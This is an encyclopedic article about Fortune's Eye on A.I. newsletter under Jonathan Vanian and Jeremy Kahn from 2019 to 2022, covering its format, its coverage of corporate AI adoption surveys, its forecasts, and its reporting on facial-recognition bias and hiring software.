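# Fortune's "Eye on A.I." newsletter under Jonathan Vanian and Jeremy Kahn, 2019 to 2022

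## What was Eye on A.I., and who wrote it?

Eye on A.I. is a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) and business from the American business magazine Fortune. It launched in March 2019, written by Jonathan Vanian, one of Fortune's technology reporters. Jeremy Kahn joined him that September, and the two shared the work until Vanian's last known issue in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wrote for business readers and assumed no technical training. A typical issue had one signed essay followed by a digest of news, job moves and research.

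### The launch and the two writers

Fortune announced Eye on A.I. on 18 March 2019 in Data Sheet, its general technology newsletter. In that issue, *Intel’s A.I. Plan Vs. Donald Trump’s*, Adam Lashinsky compared the chipmaker Intel's 13-page proposal for a national AI strategy with an executive order that President Trump had issued a month earlier, and preferred Intel's plan. He then introduced Eye on A.I. as a weekly compendium of articles about AI in business, with "a dash of considered viewpoints and original reporting". Vanian, who covered enterprise technology (the hardware and software that companies buy), would curate it.

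The first issue followed on 26 March. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) promised readers an overall view of the technology, "showing you where it excels and where it fails". By then he had covered business and technology for nearly a decade. He had also written for a special report on AI in the magazine the year before. Fortune (2018) presented his and Vauhini Vara's work there as a "reality check" on a field full of hype, an approach the newsletter continued.

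Kahn rejoined Fortune in 2019 after eight years covering technology, including AI, at Bloomberg, according to SXSW London's conference biography, *Jeremy Kahn*. His earliest known issue, *An Offer You Can’t Refuse* (Kahn, 2019), appeared on 3 September 2019 and described software that might help people negotiate. The earliest known issue with a joint byline, *Why These Two Innovations In Artificial Intelligence Are So Important* (Kahn and Vanian, 2019), followed on 17 September, although only Kahn signed the lead essay, the opening piece that gives an issue its headline.

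From then on the two men mostly took turns. Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.* topic page lists ten issues from 18 February to 21 April 2020, and the two strictly alternated. They alternated less regularly later, and the page's listing for 13 July to 19 October 2021 has eight issues by Vanian, six by Kahn and one by both. Colleagues sometimes stood in. Jeff John Roberts wrote about AI in films and television in December 2020, and Pressman (2021) introduced himself as "filling in for Jeremy" in *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up*. A quotation credited only to "Eye on A.I." could therefore come from any of at least four people.

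Both writers also published elsewhere in Fortune, often on the same subjects. In October 2019, for instance, Vanian wrote in Data Sheet about AI's effect on African-American workers, and in a separate article about OpenAI's need for capital. Fortune's *Jonathan Vanian* author listing includes both. In the spring of 2022 he was also writing raceAhead, Fortune's newsletter on race and inclusion, with Ellen McGirt.

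The last known issue under both names came out on 19 April 2022, and Vanian's last known issue, on proposals for American AI policy, came out on 24 May. According to Fortune's *Jonathan Vanian* author page, his final byline there was on a 7 July article about Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, written with Kahn and Mahnoor Khan. The journalist directory Qwoted's *Jonathan Vanian* lists him as a technology reporter at CNBC, without giving a date for the move. Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.* listing shows that Kahn continued to write a newsletter every week from 31 May until early August. Fortune was still publishing Eye on A.I. in 2026.

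### What an issue contained

The first issue, which set the pattern for later ones, opened with Vanian's essay on MARS, an invitation-only conference on machine learning, automation, robotics and space that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had held in Palm Springs the week before. More than 200 scientists and technologists attended. Vanian described talks on personalised medicine and on drone sailboats that could help forecast storms. He also reported that people he spoke to between sessions worried about AI's recent failures, such as facial-recognition software that worked less well on darker skin. Leading researchers seemed to him as perplexed by these problems as everyone else. Below the essay, he filled the standing sections as follows.

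| Section | Contents on 26 March 2019 | Where Vanian found the material |
|---|---|---|
| A.I. in the News | Five items, including a warning that hospitals could alter medical scans to fool an insurer's AI, and Facebook's failure to detect a video of the mosque shootings in New Zealand | The New York Times, Factor Daily, Politico, Colorado Public Radio; an explanation from Facebook |
| Cutting Through the Hype | Advice to put basic data tools in place before machine learning; doubts about chatbots, which could answer only the simplest questions | A report by the publisher O'Reilly; the trade site DevOps.com |
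| Eye on A.I. Talent | Three job moves, one of them by a newspaper reporter who became a data scientist for the state of California | VentureBeat and Twitter for two of the three |
| Eye on A.I. Research | Three papers: on airline revenue, antenna settings and counting parked cars | Iowa State University, the University of Texas, M.I.T. |
| Fortune on A.I. | Seven links to other articles | Fortune colleagues and contributors |
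| Brain Food | Who owns works that AI creates, and whether training on copyrighted novels counts as fair use | Krista Cox in the legal publication Above the Law |

Only the lead essay rested on Vanian's own reporting. In the rest he summarised published stories, usually in two or three sentences and usually naming the outlet, and he gave no sign of having checked them himself. An item under "A.I. in the News" is therefore evidence of what Vanian or Kahn thought business readers should know that week. The outlet that first reported a story is a better source for whether the event happened.

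The lead essays also vary in how much original reporting they contain. For the second issue, Vanian interviewed Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the three researchers who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Kahn interviewed Jared Curhan, a professor at M.I.T., for his piece on negotiation, which Fortune later corrected because Kahn had misnamed Curhan's business school and left unclear how two software companies were related. Kahn's essay of 17 September 2019, by contrast, interprets two pieces of published research and quotes nobody. Original reporting sometimes appeared further down the page. That same issue quotes Adam Wilson, the chief executive of the data-cleaning company Trifacta, days after Vanian had written a separate article about a data-cleaning company's $100 million funding round.

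The newsletter's format changed little over the years. A single item with a new heading each week soon replaced "Cutting Through the Hype", covering topics such as data scientists' job titles and the Pentagon's search for tunnels in which to train robots. The newsletter had dropped that item too by January 2021, but kept its news, talent, research and "Brain Food" sections.

### The technical terms

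In the first issue, Vanian also set out to explain machine learning, deep learning and neural networks, and how they differ. Later issues rely on these terms and two others.

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Programmers used to build spam filters by listing suspicious words. With machine learning, a programmer supplies thousands of emails that people have already sorted, and the software works out which features indicate spam.

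Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and most AI advances of the period relied on it. A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple calculations, each with adjustable settings. During training, software compares the network's answer with the correct one, changes the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Vanian (2019), in *Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning*, explained that the idea took decades to succeed because most researchers neglected it until better chips and the mass of data on the internet made it work. Bengio told him that the systems "just get better" with more data.

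Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Developers reward good results, sometimes with something as simple as points in a game, and the system becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In their joint issue of September 2019, Kahn and Vanian wrote that companies had reason to take notice because the method does not need the large stores of historical data that other kinds of AI do. Their example was InSilico Medicine, a Hong Kong start-up that had used it with university researchers to design 30,000 molecules and narrow them down to six for laboratory tests.

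Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model writes by adding a word and then predicting again from the longer text. The best-known language model of these years was OpenAI's GPT-3, a large neural network and therefore also an example of deep learning. Vanian (2021), in *3 things to watch for in A.I. in 2021*, called it "language software" and expected businesses to apply such systems to financial documents, sales calls and call-centre transcripts.

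Vanian's explanations were shorter than these and sometimes blurred the distinctions he had promised to draw. His usual phrase for neural networks, "software that learns from data", describes all of machine learning. He used it again in *My Predictions For Artificial Intelligence in 2020* (Vanian, 2020). In the second issue he called deep learning a "close cousin" of artificial intelligence, although deep learning is a branch of AI. He tended to write that in reinforcement learning computers learn by trial and error, and left out the reward. An executive could still have followed the news with these explanations, but they would not have helped one judge whether a supplier's "deep learning" product actually used deep learning.

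### The Brainstorm A.I. conference and its sponsor

Eye on A.I. also had a commercial side. Two months after the launch, on 21 May 2019, *Introducing Fortune's New Brainstorm A.I. Conference* (Vanian, 2019) devoted its whole lead essay to an event that Fortune was planning for Boston on 27 and 28 April 2020. Vanian wrote that most companies had not adopted AI because it was too complicated, too expensive or too early, and that the conference would give them a practical introduction. The essay ended with a link to apply for an invitation.

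April 2020 fell in the first months of the pandemic, and the conference did not open until 8 November 2021. In the meantime, Fortune held online events under the same name. An invitation to the second of these appears directly beneath Vanian's signature in the issue of 12 January 2021. The event, a one-hour "community conversation, presented by Accenture" about responsible AI, liability and bias, was scheduled for 26 January. Accenture is a large consulting and technology company that helps other companies adopt AI.

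The promotion grew heavier as the conference approached. Fortune's *Eye on AI* listing includes a 5 October 2021 issue by Vanian headlined "Why you should attend Brainstorm A.I." On the second morning of the conference, Vanian (2021) reported "a sense of optimism" from the first day in *The buzz at Fortune's Brainstorm A.I. conference*. The joint issue of 16 November, on cybersecurity, has a photograph of Kahn interviewing executives from Dell and Rapid7 at the conference. Fortune's event page lists Accenture as the presenting partner, and Accenture's chair and chief executive had a session that Fortune (2021) later posted as a video.

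Accenture's involvement predated the conference. In a December 2023 press release, Fortune and Accenture (2023) described the company as the "founding sponsor" of the newsletter too, though the web versions of the launch announcement and the first issue do not mention it. The sponsorship matters because Accenture stands to gain when executives conclude that AI is worth having and hard to manage without help, which is roughly what Vanian argued in May 2019. That does not show that Accenture influenced him. The press release gives the company no say over the newsletter's contents, and criticism of AI products appears throughout the newsletter, starting with the first issue. However, it is sensible to read the pieces that promote the conference as advertising. The partnership has lasted, and Fortune (2025) named Kahn as a co-chair of that year's conference and Accenture as its founding partner.

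### Gaps in the archive

The *Eye on AI* tag page on Fortune's website is a misleading guide to how much each man wrote, because it leaves out everything from 2019, including the launch. Its oldest entry is an issue of 21 January 2020.

Fortune's *Eye on AI* tag also omits many of Vanian's later issues. For 21 January to 30 June 2020 it has 13 issues, all by Kahn, although the two were alternating weekly for at least part of that time. Between 1 December 2020 and 23 March 2021, Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.* topic page lists 15 issues: eight by Kahn, three by Vanian, two by both and two by stand-ins. The *Eye on AI* tag lists only Kahn's eight and the two joint ones. Vanian's solo issues appear regularly in the *Eye on AI* listing only from 29 June 2021. For most of the period before that date, a count of topics, or of hopeful and worried headlines, based on the tag alone would reflect Kahn's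 choices and leave out Vanian's.

The missing issues are still online. The topic page for Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.* conference mixes newsletters with ordinary articles, and its oldest issue of Eye on A.I. is dated 6 August 2019. Issues from July 2019 are under Fortune's "Machine Learning" tag. Author credits need some care because the website now lists Vanian as the author of the Data Sheet announcement that Lashinsky signed. The signature at the foot of a lead essay is therefore a safer guide than the name at the top of the page.

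## What did it tell companies about adopting AI and about new research?

Vanian and Kahn repeatedly told readers that most companies using AI were getting little from it. Their evidence came mainly from surveys by consulting firms, and a consultant was often the only person they quoted.

### The adoption surveys

Vanian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hype Meets Reality*, reported on 2 July on a survey by the consulting firm KPMG of 400 executives, all with AI projects under way. Of these, 51% expected to wait three to five years for a "significant return on investment", up from 28% a year earlier. The share expecting significant results sooner had fallen from 62% to 47%. Brad Fisher, a KPMG partner, compared AI with the earlier enthusiasm for "big data", when some companies spent as much as $60 million on equipment before deciding what to do with it. He thought executives had learned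 from this and now chose a use first.

KPMG had asked about expectations. Three months later, on 15 October, Vanian (2019) reported on results in *Why Most Companies Are Failing at Artificial Intelligence*, using a survey of nearly 2,500 executives by MIT Sloan Management Review, a management journal, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Seven in ten companies reported little or no impact from AI so far. Of the companies that had invested significantly, 40% had yet to report any business gain, meaning higher sales, lower costs or a new product. Vanian went further than these numbers when he wrote in his opening sentence that most companies using AI had yet to gain "any value", because the seven in ten include companies that had gained a little.

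Kahn covered the next survey in the series on 20 October 2020. BCG and the journal had surveyed 3,000 companies in 112 countries that spring, and 57% were piloting or using AI, up from 44% in 2018. Yet only 10% had seen significant financial benefits, according to Kahn (2020), in *Why do so few businesses see financial gains from using A.I.?*

That 10% depends on a demanding definition, which Kahn gave in a note below his essay. To count, a company with annual revenue above $10 billion needed at least $100 million in extra revenue or savings, which is less than 1% of its revenue. A company with revenue below $100 million needed $5 million, which is half the annual revenue of a $10 million company. The 2019 survey had used a looser test, so the two results do not show that returns were getting worse.

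Companies' plans were also a poor guide to what they did. Lambert (2019), in *Why an Artificial Intelligence Wave Could Hit the Business World in 2020*, a separate Fortune article, reported that nearly 80% of American chief information officers intended to use more AI over the following year. But Vanian (2021), in *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020*, cited a survey by the publisher O'Reilly in which companies had spent about the same time and money on AI as before. He blamed the pandemic.

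### Who should run AI projects

BCG attributed the poor results to how companies organised their AI work. Shervin Khodabandeh, a managing director there, told Vanian that successful companies put business leaders in charge. These executives control budgets and build teams of data scientists and people from departments such as sales. When CIOs choose the projects, he said, the work becomes isolated and other executives neglect it. He advised companies to start with a change in the business, such as a new way of marketing, and let the data scientists pick the technique.

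Khodabandeh was also Kahn's source a year later. By then BCG's formula was that 10% of the effort goes into algorithms, 20% into the technology around them and 70% into organisation. Kahn gave Walmart as an example. Its software recommended what to stock, and store managers could reject a recommendation and say why. When shopping habits changed suddenly in the pandemic, managers rejected many more recommendations, and Walmart used their feedback to retrain the system. In the survey, companies that had changed many of their processes were five times more likely to profit from AI than those that had changed few. Kahn presented these changes as the reason for their success, but the survey shows only a correlation, and companies already making money from AI also have more reason to reorganise around it.

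It is hard to tell whether companies took the advice. *The State of AI 2019* (2019), by MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, described a move in the opposite direction, with IT departments replacing senior executives as the main initiators of AI projects. Vanian's *Why the C-Suite is now overseeing corporate A.I. projects* (2020) then reported that 71% of respondents to another survey said top executives "owned" their AI projects, a big jump in a year. This was apparently the survey by the data company Appen that TechCentral.ie's *AI is now a C-suite imperative* (2020) described three days later. Vanian counted chief technology officers among the top executives, so the 71% does not show that control had passed from technical managers to business ones.

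Companies had still not settled the question in 2026. The consultancy Pearl Meyer surveyed 108 executives and board members that February and March. Of the board members, 90% said that leading AI was a job for the most senior executives and their direct reports, but the senior executives gave four different answers (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). When Pearl Meyer surveyed 116 people in May and June, the managers closest to the daily work were the least convinced that anyone was clearly responsible for the decisions and results (Fortune, 2026). Both samples are small, so the percentages are rough.

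### Two figures that do not match their sources

Vanian (2022) opened *My A.I. predictions for 2022* by reporting that 57% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business in 2021, up from 45% the year before. He credited the consulting firm McKinsey, but those are its figures for emerging economies only. Across all 1,843 respondents, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) gives 56%, up from 50%, so Vanian reported twice the growth, twelve percentage points instead of six. A year later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) described adoption as having levelled off at between 50% and 60% for several years.

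The second error appeared in the launch preview in Data Sheet, in a sample of the column meant to cut through hype. Fortune told readers there that MMC had analysed 2,830 European "A.I." start-ups and discovered that 40% did not use machine learning in their products, only conventional data analytics. MMC Ventures had made a weaker claim. Its researchers found evidence of AI "material to a company's value proposition" in about 60% of cases, or 1,580 companies. The remaining companies are those for which they found no such evidence, and some of these may have used machine learning for something minor or without advertising it. MMC did not say that they used conventional analytics instead. (Its rounding is also generous, since 1,580 is 56% of 2,830.)

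Other accounts were more careful. MMC's partner Barclays (2019) wrote that 40% of the companies "demonstrate little evidence of AI". According to TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype*, David Kelnar, MMC's head of research, told Forbes that his team had reviewed the companies' websites and product documents and found no mention of evidence of AI in 40% of cases. He added that such companies were "probably not" AI companies, so the preview was close to his view but went beyond his evidence. It also left out that third-party analytical sites, rather than the firms themselves, had often classified the firms as AI start-ups, according to The Quint.

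### A robot hand, GPT-3 and transformers

The newsletter's research items usually told readers what a system did and why a company might care. The issue of 15 October 2019, for example, described how OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The system practised in a simulation for the equivalent of "tens of thousands of years" so that it could cope with whatever went wrong in the physical world. Matthias Plappert, one of the researchers, estimated that training took 64 graphics processing units (chips that perform many simple calculations at once) and 30,000 other processors.

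Vanian drew attention to the computing the robot hand required, which was probably the most useful part for his readers. A month earlier, he and Kahn had recommended reinforcement learning to companies because it needs little historical data. The robot hand showed that a company might have to pay for computing instead. But Vanian did not report how often the hand succeeded, and he quoted only OpenAI's staff.

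On 11 June 2020, OpenAI released its first commercial product, which gave developers online access to its language models. These included GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or adjustable settings. Vanian covered the release that day in an article outside the newsletter, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (2020). He wrote that the product would help developers build apps that understand human language, and that GPT-3 could answer trivia questions and do basic arithmetic. Boris Evelson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, doubted that the product would be easy to sell. Google, IBM and Microsoft already offered language services, and smaller firms had versions adapted to the vocabulary of particular industries.

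That comparison missed what was new about the product. Most AI systems did one job, but OpenAI (2020) offered a "text in, text out" service that people could try on almost any task in English. Vanian did get a commercial clue from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told him he hoped Microsoft would become a partner on the product. In September, Microsoft licensed GPT-3 for its own products (OpenAI, 2020).

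The newsletter was slow to give GPT-3 a lead essay. On 22 July 2020 the rival newsletter Axios (2020) opened with GPT-3 and suggested that people might look back on it as "the iPhone of AI". In Fortune's listing for that summer, Eye on A.I. led with robot lawyers, self-driving cars and bread-packing robots, although the headlines do not show what the shorter items covered. Kahn returned to language systems on 18 August. Kahn (2020) reminded readers in *Can A.I. understand poetry?* that he had already written a long Fortune article about them that January.

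GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer works out how relevant the words in a passage are to one another. To process the sentence "The supplier ran out of money, so it cancelled the order," for example, the network first turns each word into a list of numbers. For the word "it", the network scores the other words for relevance and should give "supplier" a high score. It then blends the numbers for the high-scoring words into those for "it". The network does the same for every word, through many layers, until the numbers for each word reflect its context. Researchers call this scoring and blending attention, and the network learns how to score during training. Merritt explains in *What Is a Transformer Model?*, an article for the chipmaker Nvidia, that attention can link words that are far apart.

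Vanian told readers what transformers do but not how they work. In *Why businesses are buzzing over transformers*, on 15 February, Vanian (2022) wrote that they are good at finding relationships between words in long passages that older software would overlook. This is correct, but he described them only as a language technology. A month later, Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that they were spreading to images. At the start of 2022, the two best systems on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, both used transformers.

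A $125 million investment in Cohere, a start-up selling language models to businesses, prompted the essay. Vanian quotes only Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez, who had worked in the Google team that developed transformers. Gomez said that most rival tools did only one task well. Vanian did not mention that OpenAI, which the essay names as a rival, had been selling a general-purpose service for 20 months, though he had covered its launch. Gomez also argued that competing to build the largest model was unproductive, and he declined to say how large Cohere's models were.

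### The forecasts for 2020, 2021 and 2022

Each January, Vanian published a short list of forecasts. The table scores them all except those on facial recognition.

| Year | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Companies will keep struggling with AI and keep spending on it | BCG found significant gains at only 10% of companies; O'Reilly found spending about level | Right |
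| 2020 | Regulation of AI "will finally happen" | Congress passed no general AI law; the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 | Wrong |
| 2020 | Start-ups will launch specialised AI chips and may begin to challenge Nvidia | New AI chips appeared, some from established firms such as Arm; Nvidia kept its lead | Half right |
| 2020 | Retailers worldwide will open cashierless stores, probably at a loss | He gave no number of stores, and outsiders rarely see one store's accounts | Too vague to score |
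| 2020 | China will play a bigger role in AI research | He named no threshold, and the trend was already visible | Too vague to score |
| 2021 | Federal AI funding will rise, and national policy may become clearer | Congress had already passed a law to coordinate AI research; in May 2022 Vanian was still writing about policy proposals | Partly right |
| 2021 | Businesses will use AI more to analyse documents, calls and transcripts | Overall adoption rose, and call-centre automation was among the three commonest uses | Probably right |
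| 2022 | The pandemic may slow new projects, but companies will not cut back on AI | Adoption stayed between 50% and 60% | Broadly right |
| 2022 | Large technology companies will buy AI security firms | Google agreed to buy the security firm Mandiant, best known for investigating breaches | Partly right |
| 2022 | Healthcare will see more major AI papers and drug partnerships | Google's DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all known proteins | Right on research |
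| 2022 | Large software companies will "eye" start-ups that make machine-learning tools | Nobody outside the companies can check whom they considered buying | Cannot be scored |

Vanian's predictions were most accurate when he expected things to continue as they were. His clearest error was about regulation. The news section of the same issue included a better estimate, in his summary of a Wall Street Journal report that the United States and Europe might introduce rules within 18 months. The European proposal came within that period. In October 2020, Kahn was still quoting a lawyer who said the law had not settled whether the builder or the user of a faulty AI system should pay for the harm.

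Vanian based the security forecast partly on McKinsey's finding that more companies recognised cybersecurity than any other AI risk. McKinsey reported in the same sentence that fewer respondents had named it than in 2020, but Vanian left that out. Five weeks after the forecast, according to Fortune's listing, he published an issue whose headline quoted an expert calling deep learning "a completely terrible idea for security".

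The 2022 list makes no forecast about systems that write text, although OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. It comes closest when it mentions start-ups that generate artificial data for training other models. A year earlier, Vanian had made language systems one of his three themes, under the heading "Business gets some help from A.I. writers", and had seen no sign that their progress was slowing. Even then, he expected companies to use them mostly for analysis. He was still interested in the subject when he wrote the 2022 list, since the essay on transformers followed within a month. He seems to have seen language models as a tool for developers, and he did not predict a product that the public would use directly.

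### The reliance on consultants and vendors

In September 2022, four months after Vanian's last known issue, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list of common faults in reporting on AI. They explained on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that they had studied more than 50 stories from five outlets. Fortune was not one of them, but several of the faults apply to its newsletter.

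In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) warn against treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral, and say that an article quoting only or mainly such people is likely to be too optimistic. The KPMG, BCG, robot-hand and Cohere pieces all quote only people from the organisation whose work they describe. So does a separate article, *Most Executives Fear Their Companies Will Fail If They Don't Adopt A.I* (Vanian, 2019), about a survey by Accenture, the later conference sponsor. Vanian interviewed only the report's co-author. In the survey, 75% of 1,500 executives believed they risked going out of business within five years if they did not "scale" AI. The headline changed this finding, because scaling AI means using it widely and a company can adopt it without doing that.

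That and the McKinsey and MMC figures are examples of another fault on the list, misreporting what a study found. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to comparisons with the brain, and Vanian described neural networks as software made to "loosely mimic how the human brain learns".

In its defence, the newsletter was often sceptical. The KPMG issue also quotes a former employee of Dynamic Yield, a start-up that McDonald's had bought, who admitted that it began calling itself an AI company because of market demand. Vanian passed on warnings that AI products in healthcare might not live up to their promises, and an outside expert's caution about Google's research on breast-cancer screening. He also covered human labour, which Kapoor and Narayanan find neglected elsewhere. The issue on transformers ends with an item on the Kenyan workers who viewed disturbing content for Facebook.

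This defence works better against the charge of optimism than against the charge of dependence. Like Accenture, the other consulting firms stood to gain from news that companies struggle with AI, and the firms tended to trace the struggles to something they could help with. BCG, which advises on management, said 70% of the work was organisational, while Accenture, which sells technology services, pointed to badly managed data. The finding that returns were low is fairly secure, since several surveys with different methods produced it. The explanations needed a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell, which the issues on the KPMG and BCG surveys did not include.

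Outside experts were available to cite. When VentureBeat's weekly AI column discussed GPT-3, it cited Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who had co-written a paper warning against the hype around language models. Vanian's article on OpenAI's first product included an independent analyst, Evelson, and mentioned critics who accused the company of overhyping its technology, but it did not name the critics or explain their argument.

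## How did Vanian and Kahn cover bias and facial recognition?

Vanian and Kahn relied less on consultants when they wrote about algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors that affect some groups of people more than others. Between them they quoted civil-liberties lawyers, academics and government scientists. Vanian mostly reported what could go wrong, while Kahn was more willing to defend the technology by pointing out that people make the same decisions badly. Much of Vanian's work on the subject ran outside Eye on A.I., in separate Fortune articles and in raceAhead.

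### Unbalanced training data

Facial recognition software identifies a person, or verifies their identity, from an image of their face. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. During training, developers adjust the network until two photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. To check a new photograph, the software compares its list with a stored one and scores how similar they are. The operator chooses a threshold, say 90 out of 100, and the software reports a match for any pair that scores higher.

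If the training photographs include few dark-skinned women, the network gets little training in telling them apart. Two light-skinned strangers might score 60 and two dark-skinned strangers 92, so the software wrongly matches only the second pair. Raising the threshold to 95 would prevent that mistake, but the software would also miss more true matches.

In the first issue of Eye on A.I., Vanian briefly attributed bias in facial recognition to datasets with too few people from some ethnic groups. Cameras add to the problem because the light sensors in phones rarely record dark skin accurately, as Brian Brackeen, who founded the facial-recognition company Kairos, explained in YES! Magazine's *Can Facial Recognition Overcome Its Racial Bias?* (2020). The same article notes that algorithms made in Asia tend to do well on Asian men and less well on white men, which fits the idea that the choice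 of training faces matters.

The best-known measurements come from "Gender Shades", a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing whether a face was male or female. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published a test of 189 algorithms for a different task, matching faces. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, although the gap varied widely between algorithms.

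Vanian usually reduced all this to one statement, that facial recognition works better on white men than on women and people of colour. In *Bias in A.I. is a big, thorny, ethical issue*, a raceAhead issue (McGirt and Vanian, 2021), he said he had "lost count" of the times he had written it. The generalisation was sound, but it was little help to an executive choosing a product because it gave no figure and did not separate false matches from missed ones.

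In a separate article, *What companies can do to combat A.I. bias*, Vanian (2021) relayed a Fortune panel's advice to train on more varied faces and make development teams more diverse. Kahn had already shown how companies could go wrong when collecting those faces. His lead essay of 8 October 2019, *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019), drew on a New York Daily News report about Randstad, a recruitment firm working for Google. Randstad's workers offered Black people $5 gift cards to play a "selfie game" on a phone, without making clear that the phone was capturing their faces to train an algorithm. Some workers said Google managers had told them to target homeless people, who were unlikely to understand what they were agreeing to.

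Google said it wanted the pictures to make the face-unlocking feature on its Pixel 4 phone as fair as possible. It suspended the project and began investigating Randstad. IBM had collected a million varied faces from the photo site Flickr and other public sites without asking the people pictured. Kahn found Google's secrecy "appalling" and suggested that synthetic data, which researchers create to resemble real data, might eventually offer an alternative. It is only a partial alternative, because software that generates artificial faces has usually been trained on real photographs and can reproduce the gaps in them.

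### Police use, and the forecasts

On 15 October 2019, Vanian included two short items on government use. The first, from New Scientist, reported that the British government had used passport technology it knew worked poorly on darker skin. Vanian called this facial recognition, but the sentence he quoted describes a "photo checking service" on a website. Such a service judges whether an applicant's picture is acceptable and doesn't need to identify anyone, so the likely harm was a rejected photograph rather than a mistaken identity. The second item, from the San Francisco Chronicle, covered a new California law barring police from using facial recognition in their body cameras from January.

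Police use of facial recognition became a much bigger story in June 2020, during the protests over the death of George Floyd, a Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer had pinned down. On 10 June, Amazon stopped selling its Rekognition service to police for a year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. IBM had announced earlier that week that it would stop selling facial recognition. In a separate article, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, Vanian (2020) described a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots. Amazon had replied that the ACLU used too low a threshold. A higher one would have produced fewer false matches, but we can't tell from Amazon's reply which threshold a police force would choose.

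During the pause, Amazon would still supply Rekognition to groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims, including Marinus Analytics, which works with law enforcement. Vanian reported this in his last paragraph but did not mention that police might therefore still benefit from the software indirectly. He gave critics plenty of space, including Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, who called the pause a publicity stunt and predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving the software and lobbying for weak rules.

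Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". Smith explains further down in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) that Microsoft was not selling to those departments anyway, although the headline suggests a change of practice. Vanian also quoted an ACLU lawyer, Matt Cagle, who accused Microsoft of promoting state laws that would legitimise and expand police use. That made the pledge look less generous, since a company that helps to write the rules can influence when its own condition is met.

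In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). The three companies' decisions did not bind other suppliers, such as Clearview AI, a start-up that lets police search a huge collection of faces copied from the internet. Eye on A.I. ran quite different headlines about surveillance in successive weeks of March 2021. Fortune lists Kahn's "Not all A.I. surveillance is a bad thing" on 16 March and, on 23 March, Pressman's warning that more "bad actors" might follow Clearview.

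Vanian made forecasts about facial recognition in two of his January lists. For 2020, he expected cities and states to keep filling the gaps in federal rules, as San Francisco had done for police use. He was right. Boston and Portland, Oregon, banned their city agencies from using the technology that year. For 2021, he predicted more state and local laws, and Maine passed statewide limits. He also saw no sign that use was slowing, and thought companies "could" spend more on the software to identify workers returning after the pandemic, but he gave no amount to check that prediction against.

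### Hiring software

The longest piece by either writer on bias in hiring is Kahn's lead essay of 19 January 2021. HireVue sells software that records job candidates answering a standard set of questions and can rank them by their responses. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that this use of AI was unfair and deceptive. Kahn (2021) reports in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that the company denied doing anything illegal, but announced in 2020 that it had stopped analysing candidates' facial expressions.

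Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data had contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the data added too little to justify the concern it caused. Assessing candidates' faces had therefore brought HireVue almost no benefit, and it lost little by dropping the feature.

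HireVue had just published the results of an audit by a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticizing algorithmic decisions. The auditors mostly approved of HireVue's efforts against bias but recommended checking how the software treated different accents. Minority candidates were also more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know". The software had difficulty scoring these answers and sent a disproportionate number of those interviews to human reviewers.

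Kahn concluded that other businesses should follow HireVue's example. He added that the alternative to such software was "hiring nihilism" rather than perfect fairness. Hiring nihilism is the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's view that people predict job performance so badly that all hiring is arbitrary. Comparing the software with human hiring is reasonable, because human interviewers are biased too. But the argument works only if HireVue's software predicts performance better than interviewers do, and Kahn gives no evidence that it does. He quotes interviews only with HireVue's executives, not with the auditors or the group that had complained.

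An audit for bias would not show whether hiring software works, because software that scored candidates at random would favour no group but would be useless. For the lead essay of 23 November, *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning*, Vanian (2021) interviewed Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University. She wondered whether some tools produced only "random noise" that vendors called AI in order to charge more. She supported using software to sort large numbers of applications, but said nobody knew whether video analysis predicted how well a person would do the job.

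A New York City bill prompted the interview. It required independent bias audits of hiring software and made employers tell applicants when they used it. Stoyanovich called it the first American attempt to regulate automated hiring, but the same essay mentions an earlier Illinois law on video analysis, so New York's was at most the first to cover hiring software more generally. She wished the New York bill had required more thorough audits, which could have exposed bias against older or disabled applicants.

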